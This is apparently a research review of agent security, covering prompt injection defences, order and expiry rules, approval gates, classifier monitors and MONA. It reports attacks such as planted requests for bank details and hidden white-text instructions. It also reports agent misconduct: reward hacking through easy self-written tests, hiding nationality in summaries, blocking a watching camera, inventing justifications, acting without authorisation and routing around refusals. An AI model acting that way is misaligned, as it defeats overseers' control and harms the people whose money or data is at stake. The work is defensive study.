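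The planner therefore has to write code for documents it hasn't seen, and some tasks fail as a result. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They used only the separation between planner and reader, without policies. Successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. All the remaining attacks worked because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated those instructions as trusted. Passing the untrusted text in separate variables stopped these attacks too.

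Adding policies further reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on 21 Slack messaging tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Depending on the model, the agent completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them.

Policies may still be needed even though the models in that test resisted every attack without them, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison describes a study in which attackers who could adapt their methods broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop almost every attack.

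*Language-Based Agent Control* also simulates a worst case for its system, ELBA, by making the part that reads untrusted text obey the attacker. Without policies, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With label-based policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the number of legitimate tasks completed during these attacks fell from 494–558 to 294–351. This is the best evidence here that labels still work when the model has been completely fooled, and that they block many legitimate tasks.

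### FORGE: tracing what influenced an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which lets the agent read untrusted text as usual. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before the agent acts, a rule engine follows these links backwards. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the trail includes both untrusted text and sensitive data.

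Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule on an agent that had to summarise a document containing instructions to leak top-secret files. With only a prompt against leaking data, the agent leaked the files in all five trials. With FORGE it leaked them in none, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

Their AgentDojo test was much larger, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, each run five times on GPT-4o. In every setting below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against planted instructions.

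| Additional protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Only the tools that the request seems to need | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with rules about each action's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE with the label policy from FIDES | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The rules about origin check whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. They can therefore allow a payment after the agent has read an untrusted invoice, whereas the label policy forbids it. The last row probably underrates FIDES, because the test seems to have applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's standard agent, without the hidden variables that FIDES relies on. In Costa and colleagues' own tests on GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both had to obey the policies.

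A loss of 21 percentage points would send about 85 more of the accounts agent's 400 monthly invoices back to clerks. The actual loss could be much smaller, since GPT-4o is an old model and all the invoices follow a similar pattern.

FORGE can also cover memory. In a case study on OpenClaw, information could cross a boundary between agents through shared memory, and FORGE's rules blocked that flow.

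### The Rule of Two

A company without software for tracking labels can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter something outside itself, such as a ledger) or communicate externally.

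An agent that needs all three in one session must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which describes the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's rule also includes changes of state, which extends it to harm such as fraudulent payments.

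The accounts agent has all three properties: it reads strangers' emails, uses the supplier register and payment system, and sends money and messages. The table shows what would happen to the planted request for bank details if the company removed one of these properties.

| Property removed | Change to the agent | Effect on the planted request | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted input | It reads emails only from vetted suppliers | A stranger's email never reaches the model | Clerks process the other invoices |
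| Sensitive access | It works on a test system with invented suppliers | It can leak only invented details | It can't pay real invoices |
| Changing state or communicating | It drafts payments and emails for a person to release | The email remains a draft | A person decides on 400 payments a month and every email |

The theft succeeds only if the request reaches the model, the model reaches the bank details, and the details leave the company. Blocking any one of these steps stops the theft, however persuasive the email is. Meta supports the rule with this reasoning and reports no experiments. The reasoning also depends on removing the property completely, and a criminal who takes over a vetted supplier's mailbox would get past the version in the first row.

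Meta's rule applies per session, so the company could have one session read the invoice and a new one make the payment. This helps only if the material passed between them can't carry an instruction. An order number from a fixed list is probably fine, but a free-text comments field would let the planted request through, as would notes kept in memory.

One objection to the rule is that an agent can do harm with only two of the properties. For example, planted text could lead an agent with no private data to delete a ledger. Meta's definition partly covers this case, because an important ledger counts as a sensitive system. But the company then has to identify everything an attacker might want to damage, which makes the rule less simple.

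Prompt injection is also only one source of harm. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. In AISI's July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders while pursuing its assigned task, so keeping out untrusted text would not have been enough to prevent the attacks.

The most practical objection is that the accounts agent can't do its job without all three properties, so the rule falls back on human approval. Willison and Meta both recognise that people may give that approval without thinking. The rule helps identify a dangerous design, but it doesn't show which of the month's 400 payments need attention.

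### When the agent or its monitor needs more context

Withholding information can make an agent's decisions worse. A planner that doesn't receive the invoice email can't detect that a letter about new bank details looks forged. The quarantined model could check whether the message mentions a change of account, but somebody has to think of that question in advance.

A monitor may also need data that the agent must not have. Suppose an employee registers a fake supplier using their own bank account. The payment system could catch this by comparing suppliers' bank details with the payroll, which the accounts agent has no legitimate reason to read.

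The monitor's reply can then leak what the company withheld. FORGE returns reasons for a refusal so that the agent can correct its request, which works well when an approval is missing. But if the reply is "this account belongs to an employee", the agent learns payroll information that it could repeat in an email. "Held for review" reveals much less. Even that answer would let an agent test accounts one by one, so the system should also limit repeated attempts.

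If the monitor is a language model that reads invoices, it has both untrusted input and sensitive access. Under Meta's rule, it should not be able to send messages or change records unsupervised. It could instead return one of a few fixed verdicts to the payment system. Ordinary software can sometimes handle a secret so that neither model sees it. FORGE, for example, can add a password or key to an approved web request, so the agent never needs to hold it.

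### Checking the labels and who lifts them

Labels can reduce the number of decisions people have to make. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used as their baseline an agent that needs approval for every consequential action. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, it needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Basic labels reduced this to 32.4 and FIDES to 18.8, with similar completion rates. The researchers caution that labels can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. Labels don't prevent ordinary errors, such as misreading a genuine invoice.

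Someone also has to check that the labels are right. If clerks copy new bank details from emails into the supplier register, which looks trustworthy, an attacker's account number becomes trusted as soon as a clerk types it in. A reviewer should find out where each of the register's fields comes from and who can change it. They can also email a test invoice containing a planted request to check that the harness labels the email as untrusted and blocks the reply.

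*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that proof of origin, such as a digital signature on a document, could justify looser labels for some sources. A signature on an invoice would show which supplier sent it, but not that the amount is correct.

The riskiest moments come when a person overrides a label. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. Endorsing an email that lists ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals, but the endorsement covers everything in the email. A clerk may endorse an invoice without noticing an instruction hidden in white text on a white page, and the agent can then act on that instruction without asking again. The approval screen should therefore show both the page as a person sees it and the text the model will read. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to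 future work.

Prudentia has no equivalent for confidentiality labels. Whether releasing private data is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person has to approve each message that would break the policy. The accounts team could do the same for bank details, and log every endorsement with the text the clerk saw and the payments that followed. A reviewer with limited time should start with that log, because one mistaken endorsement can let through several bad payments.

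## Time constraints: order, duration, expiry and planning horizon

When a clerk endorses an email or a manager approves a payment, the agent may not act on that decision until days later, by which time the facts behind it may have changed. A limit on how long an approval lasts is one kind of time constraint. Three other limits share the name but work differently:

- Order: one step must come before another. The agent may pay an invoice only after matching it with a purchase order.
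- Duration: the agent may use only so many steps, minutes or pounds, in total or per hour.
- Expiry: a permission lapses after a set time, or when a fact it depended on changes.
- Planning horizon: during training, the developer rewards the model only for results up to a certain number of steps ahead.

### Writing an order rule

A payment request doesn't show whether the match came first, so software has to check the order of the agent's actions. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example in which two runs produce the same answer, one after searching and reading files and the other without looking anything up.

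The usual notation for order rules is linear temporal logic, which dates from 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- `G p` ("globally"): p holds at every step.
- `F p` ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- `p W q` ("weak until"): p holds until q happens, and if q never happens, p holds throughout.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use "weak until" to forbid an agent from booking travel before it has checked the distance. "No payment before a match with a purchase order" has the same form:

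```
¬pay(i) W matched(i)
```

The sign ¬ means "not", and i stands for one invoice. The agent must not pay invoice i until it has matched i with an order, and if it never finds a match, it must never pay i. Without the i, a single match would allow every later payment, even for unmatched invoices.

Software must also be able to observe `matched(i)`. The comparison isn't one of the agent's six tool calls, so the company would have to make it a separate call with a recorded result. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own report, since Anand and colleagues found that travel-booking agents often invented an urgent reason to justify booking business class.

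An agent that never pays anybody also satisfies the formula. A second rule, `F (paid(i) ∨ queried(i))`, requires the agent to pay or query each invoice eventually (∨ means "or"). The company needs a third rule against paying twice, because the first formula stops restricting payments once the match has happened.

### How Agent-C checks the order

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which checks order rules while the model is generating a tool call. In its rule language, the payment rule might look like this:

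```
before(
  submit_payment(invoice = i), True,
  m:match_order(invoice = j),
  i == j && output(m) == "match"
)
```

Every payment needs an earlier `match_order` call for the same invoice, and that call must have returned "match". `True` means that the rule covers all payments. Suppose the model tries to pay the packaging invoice without matching it:

1. The model writes the payment call. Agent-C reads the tool's name and arguments before the harness carries anything out.
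2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to its record of earlier calls and results, then translates the record and the rule into logical formulas.
3. An SMT solver looks for any way to continue the run without breaking the rule. It finds none, because no later call can put a match before this payment.
4. Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can go back to the start of the call and make the same choice less likely. With a model that a provider hosts, it has to query the model again.
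5. If the model now requests the match, the call goes through. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C puts an error message in its context.

Agent-C's solver tests whether the run can still comply, so it can also handle rules that require a later action. If a rule requires a ledger entry after each payment, Agent-C allows the payment and checks for the entry when the agent tries to finish.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

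| Model and tasks | Followed policy: alone | Followed policy: with Agent-C | Completed task: alone | Completed task: with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
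| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

In another 17 retail tasks, a simulated user pressed for something the policy forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

The perfect scores are largely a result of the design, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks one of its rules, whether or not those rules capture the whole policy. The completion rates are more informative because they show that agents could still complete tasks when the order was enforced. AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B (38.7%), but its agent followed the policy in only 79.3% of the airline tasks. Agent-C also made ordinary tasks with that model 44% slower than with no safeguards.

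The tests cover only two kinds of customer service, and somebody has to supply the rules. Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while it works, which is unrealistic for a supplier register that clerks edit all day.

Blocking a call may not show the agent what to do next, so Anand and colleagues' system, MENTOR, uses the rules to identify calls that would make progress and suggests one, such as checking the distance. It also prevents the agent from ending the task while a duty is outstanding. With this help, small open-weight models complied better than proprietary models without it.

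### How often agents act too early

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents act before establishing the facts they need. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six areas, including finance and healthcare. For example, an agent asked to refund a duplicate charge must first confirm that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Software replays the run to check whether the agent established every required fact about that particular charge before acting. If it did not, the run counts as a failure even if the refund was correct.

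The researchers tested five models in two harnesses each, for ten combinations. In cases that called for a single action, the agents that acted did so too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of runs. The rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 38.8% to 50.4%. When agents acted after establishing the facts, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations. Acting too early was therefore a much bigger problem than acting incorrectly, and an order rule can prevent agents from acting too early.

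These rates may overstate how often an agent would break an explicit rule, because the agents didn't receive the list of required facts. But a general warning may not be enough. When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, three agents still acted in about half of the runs, and telling them that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference.

Asking an agent about the rules is also a poor test of whether it will follow them. Three of the combinations correctly judged at least 95% of a set of proposed actions but succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate and act themselves.

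### Caps on steps, minutes and money

The company might limit the accounts agent to 30 tool calls per invoice and five payments an hour. Thirty calls are more than enough for an ordinary invoice, but the limit stops an agent that keeps searching for an order that doesn't exist.

Order rules and caps need different software. Linear temporal logic counts steps, and three steps might take three seconds, or three days if the agent is waiting for a supplier's reply. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, explains that basic temporal logic can require an alarm within a fixed number of steps but can't limit a rate over a rolling period, because it can't do the arithmetic. The hourly cap therefore needs a clock and a running count. Dantas and colleagues describe a variant, signal temporal logic, that works in continuous time and measures how far a system is from breaking a limit.

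A cap on calls can stop a run at a bad moment. If the cap is thirty and the thirtieth call is the payment, the agent can't record it in the ledger, and the next run may pay the invoice again. The harness should refuse to start a payment unless enough calls remain to make and record it.

Spending caps do little against cheating, because cheating often uses few tokens. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tested agents on software tasks lasting several hours, attempted cheats used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so a tight budget would stop the honest work first. But none of the attempted cheats earned a reward.

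Shorter tasks may do more to limit reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the worst gap due to reward hacking was 21 percentage points on programming tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But these were different tasks, so the result doesn't show that splitting up a large task would reduce reward hacking.

### Approved on Monday, paid on Friday

On Monday a manager approves a payment of £1,840 to the packaging supplier, due on Friday. The supplier register shows an account ending in 4471. On Wednesday a clerk receives a letter about new bank details and changes the account to one ending in 9026. On Friday the agent looks up the account and requests the payment.

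The invoice still matches the order, and the approval came before the payment, so the agent has followed the order rules. But nobody approved a payment to 9026. The outcome depends on what the approval covers:

| Rule for approvals | What happens on Friday | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals never lapse | The money goes to 9026 | The approval outlives the facts behind it |
| Approvals lapse after 24 hours | The system refuses the payment | A change an hour after approval could still get through, and payments with no changes need a second approval |
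| The approval covers only £1,840 to 4471 | The system refuses to pay 9026 | If the agent reuses Monday's account number, the system pays 4471, which the supplier may have closed |
| The approval covers only that payment, and only while the bank details are unchanged | The system refuses to pay either account | The payment system has to check the register at the moment of payment |

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues for the last approach, which he calls commit-time authorization. Just before an action takes effect, the system must find one approval that is still in force, covers exactly this action and rests on facts that are still true.

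A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose another manager approves 9026 on Thursday and then withdraws the approval. Monday's approval is still in force, and Thursday's has the current account number. Software that checked these two conditions separately could find each one met by a different approval and pay 9026, although no single approval meets both.

The final check and the payment must also be a single operation, or the details could change between them. If different systems handle approvals and payments, the approval system can issue a short-lived, single-use permit that the payment system uses up as it pays.

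Similar failures have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In five of them, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

He also tested whether agents notice such changes. The instructions allowed an action only while its approval and the facts behind it still held, and the researchers' software changed one of these during the task. The table shows how often each agent completed an action that was no longer authorised. The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider's filter blocked some runs.

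| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the current status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The results in the first column were partly unavoidable, because the agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. But the four models with complete data still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those 14 cases. A notice worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always used it.

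A notice doesn't help if the model has no chance to read it. LangChain, a common framework for building agents, can pause a tool call for approval and then run it without checking again. In Santos-Grueiro's test, it carried out all 28 changes that had lost their authorisation during the pause. A check outside the model blocked all 28 in matching runs.

Such checks can be too sensitive. Santos-Grueiro's policy cancelled an approval when any part of the record changed, so changes to irrelevant fields blocked some actions. The company should tie its approvals to the supplier's bank details so that a new phone number doesn't hold up payments.

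A company can't list every fact that might matter, so a time limit is still a useful fallback. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that a credential can remain valid after its task is finished or expire halfway through. It suggests also limiting how many times the credential can be used and tying permission to the task. But if time limits are very short, people may tire of renewing approvals and grant broad, lasting ones instead.

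*Approved Too Late* (2026) notes that existing checks on agents' actions don't estimate how long an approval will stay valid as the surrounding system changes. Shajari avoids the need for this estimate by numbering each version of an agent's authority. For example, if a trading order was approved under version 41 but the agent's limit has since been reduced, creating version 42, the system rejects the order when it leaves the queue.

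### Planning horizon: MONA

The fourth kind of limit applies during training. Suppose a developer trains an agent to write a checklist for comparing invoices with orders and then make the comparison, and rewards it for each item that passes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the comparison also reinforces the choices the agent made when writing the checklist, so it can learn to write a checklist that is easy to pass. Each item may look reasonable, so a person reviewing the checklist could miss the problem.

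Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods train the agent to maximise different quantities at each step:

```
ordinary training:  r(now) + γ·r(next step) + γ²·r(step after) + ...
MONA:               r(now) + approval(now)
```

Here r is the reward and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future rewards count. MONA replaces the future rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the current step will be later, made without seeing how it turns out. The agent would then be rewarded only for how good the checklist looks, and would gain nothing more from making the comparison easier.

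The agent can still carry out long tasks. It learns to plan ahead where the overseer can see the value of doing so, but training gives it no incentive to set up later rewards in ways the overseer doesn't understand.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Programming.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests, and its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code.
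- **Loans.** The model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the summary's tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality.
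- **A grid game.** The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes, but MONA did not.

In the first two settings, both methods used the same feedback, so the difference came from how they used it in training. The researchers designed these small environments to tempt the agent, and the two with language models had only two steps each.

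The protection also depends on how the overseer determines approval. When the researchers based approval on what happened after another model acted on the summary, the loan agent again learned to hide nationality. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers.

The drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

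*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested the grid game with a trained model as the overseer, which is closer to what a developer could afford at scale. The first two rows come from the original study's published data.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

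The last row is weak evidence that a trained overseer prevents cheating, because an agent that rarely completes the task has probably not learned enough to cheat either. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and more training could improve the agent or bring back the cheating.

### What people still have to check, and how quickly

Even when software enforces the order of steps, people have to decide what the rule requires, such as whether the agent must confirm delivery before paying. Caps can also leave people with unfinished jobs. If an agent stops because it has reached a limit of thirty calls, somebody has to check whether it has already paid the invoice before restarting it.

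An expired approval goes back to the manager, who may approve it again out of habit, so the screen should show what has changed since Monday, with the new account number beside the old one. Unlike an expiry, a planning horizon isn't visible to the company in the agent's logs. Most of the oversight happens during training, when the developer's overseers judge individual steps, but the company still has to look for cheating within a step.

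To prevent a bad payment, a person has to notice it, decide what to do and stop it before the money leaves. In AISI's July 2026 test, staff were far slower to notice the problem than to stop it. Suppose the accounts team's monitor takes one minute to flag a payment, a clerk sees the alert within 30 minutes during working hours, and checking it takes another ten. A one-hour hold on payments would then give the clerk enough time. But if the payment is flagged on a Friday evening, the hold would end before the clerk sees the alert, unless it counts only working hours or the payment waits for someone to release it.

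If the company can't hold payments, it can cap them to limit the damage in those 41 minutes. At five payments an hour and £5,000 each, the agent could send at most £25,000 before the clerk stops it. A hold is safer, but the facts could change during the extra hour, so the payment system should check the approval when the hold ends.

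## Overseeing a single action

A hold gives the accounts team time to examine a payment, but a person or a program still has to decide whether to release it. Coding agents require the same kind of decision many times an hour, and their developers used to have the user approve or refuse each risky command. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving most of these decisions to a second language model. The evidence supports this for clearly dangerous commands, but it is much weaker for actions that are wrong only because they break a limit the user never mentioned.

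### Which actions need a gate

Whether an action needs a gate depends on how easily the company can undo it, how far its effects reach and whether the user authorised it. Payments need a gate, and so do emails to suppliers, because nobody can unsend an email. Payments and supplier emails make up about 420 of the accounts agent's 2,400 monthly calls.

Coding agents seem to need a gate for an even smaller share of their actions. Codex's reviewer model examines only requests to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.

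Authorisation is the hardest of the three properties to judge. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high but the user has sufficiently authorised it. A low risk can therefore make up for missing authorisation. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex's reviewer on 84 actions that went beyond what the user had explicitly permitted. The reviewer rated the authorisation as low for 76 of them. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

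A gate like this might let the accounts agent make a £60 payment that nobody had asked for, because £60 isn't much money. The gate should block any unauthorised payment, whatever the amount.

### What the reviewer sees

Many approval prompts don't show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

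A prompt that reads "Pay £1,840 to account ending 4471" has the same fault, because it doesn't show the clerk whether the invoice matches an order. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to show more information. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and asked each to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

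| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

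Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Whether arranging them helped further is uncertain, because the margin of error includes zero. At 33 seconds each, a clerk could review 400 payments in less than four hours a month, while reviewing all 2,400 calls would take 22 hours. But a clerk who almost never sees a bad request would probably be less alert than the volunteers, who saw one every other time.

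*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether the user could recover from the action. For a payment, that might be a note that the bank can't recall the money after 5 p.m.

### What happens after a refusal

By default, Progent sends a blocked agent a message inviting it to try other tools or arguments. Codex's message is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent must not use a workaround to get the same outcome. It should either find a materially safer way or ask the user. In the breakdown of 10,000 actions, the agent found a safer way after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three.

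Both companies limit repeated attempts. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. Even in three attempts, a gate that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let at least one through 43% of the time if the attempts were independent. Real attempts won't be independent, but the risk of one getting through is another reason to send a refused payment straight to a clerk.

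People who refuse an agent's action may be unable to tell whether it still respects the limit they tried to set. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had this problem after turning down several requests, when the agent carried on by another route.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the figure was 97%.

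Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more critically. But attentive users would also approve most permission requests, since most commands are harmless. Rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes, so the higher rate doesn't show that users found dangers in the plans.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It isn't clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. Also, 62% of users had disabled prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of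 interactive sessions started with prompts disabled. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command that began with "python".

Models often review actions that would otherwise get no review. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, criticises commercial agents because they tend to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

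### The August 2026 study

Anthropic compared people with its own classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's "auto mode". A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

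The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed six that testers refused. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers didn't refuse about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Some may not have understood the commands, or may have seen no reason to worry about damage in a test environment.

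Anthropic ran this study on a product it sells, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with a list of things to block. The study doesn't show how the testers or the classifier would do with a command that looks ordinary but affects the wrong files. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands each refused, which matters because a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

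Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People may have used the two modes for different kinds of task, so the mode itself may not have caused the difference.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

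### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three tiers of actions:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
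3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage examines the same material and reasons before it answers. This saves computation because most actions pass the first stage.

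The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and it doesn't receive tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results for prompt injection before the agent reads them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions.

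If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell without tool results whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. A classifier for the accounts agent would have the same problem with account numbers. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex does receive tool outputs. It caught 90.3% of actions in OpenAI's synthetic tests of agents exceeding their instructions, but the two companies used different tests, so this doesn't show which design is better.

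Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Part of the classifier | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Because the estimate rests on only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

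Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has since spent two weeks attacking the classifier, and Anthropic's fixes reduced the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against recent Claude models without it.

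Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop one kind of attack. A software package might include instructions for the agent to download test files with a program that steals data. The command would look like an ordinary part of the job.

### Why another test found 81%

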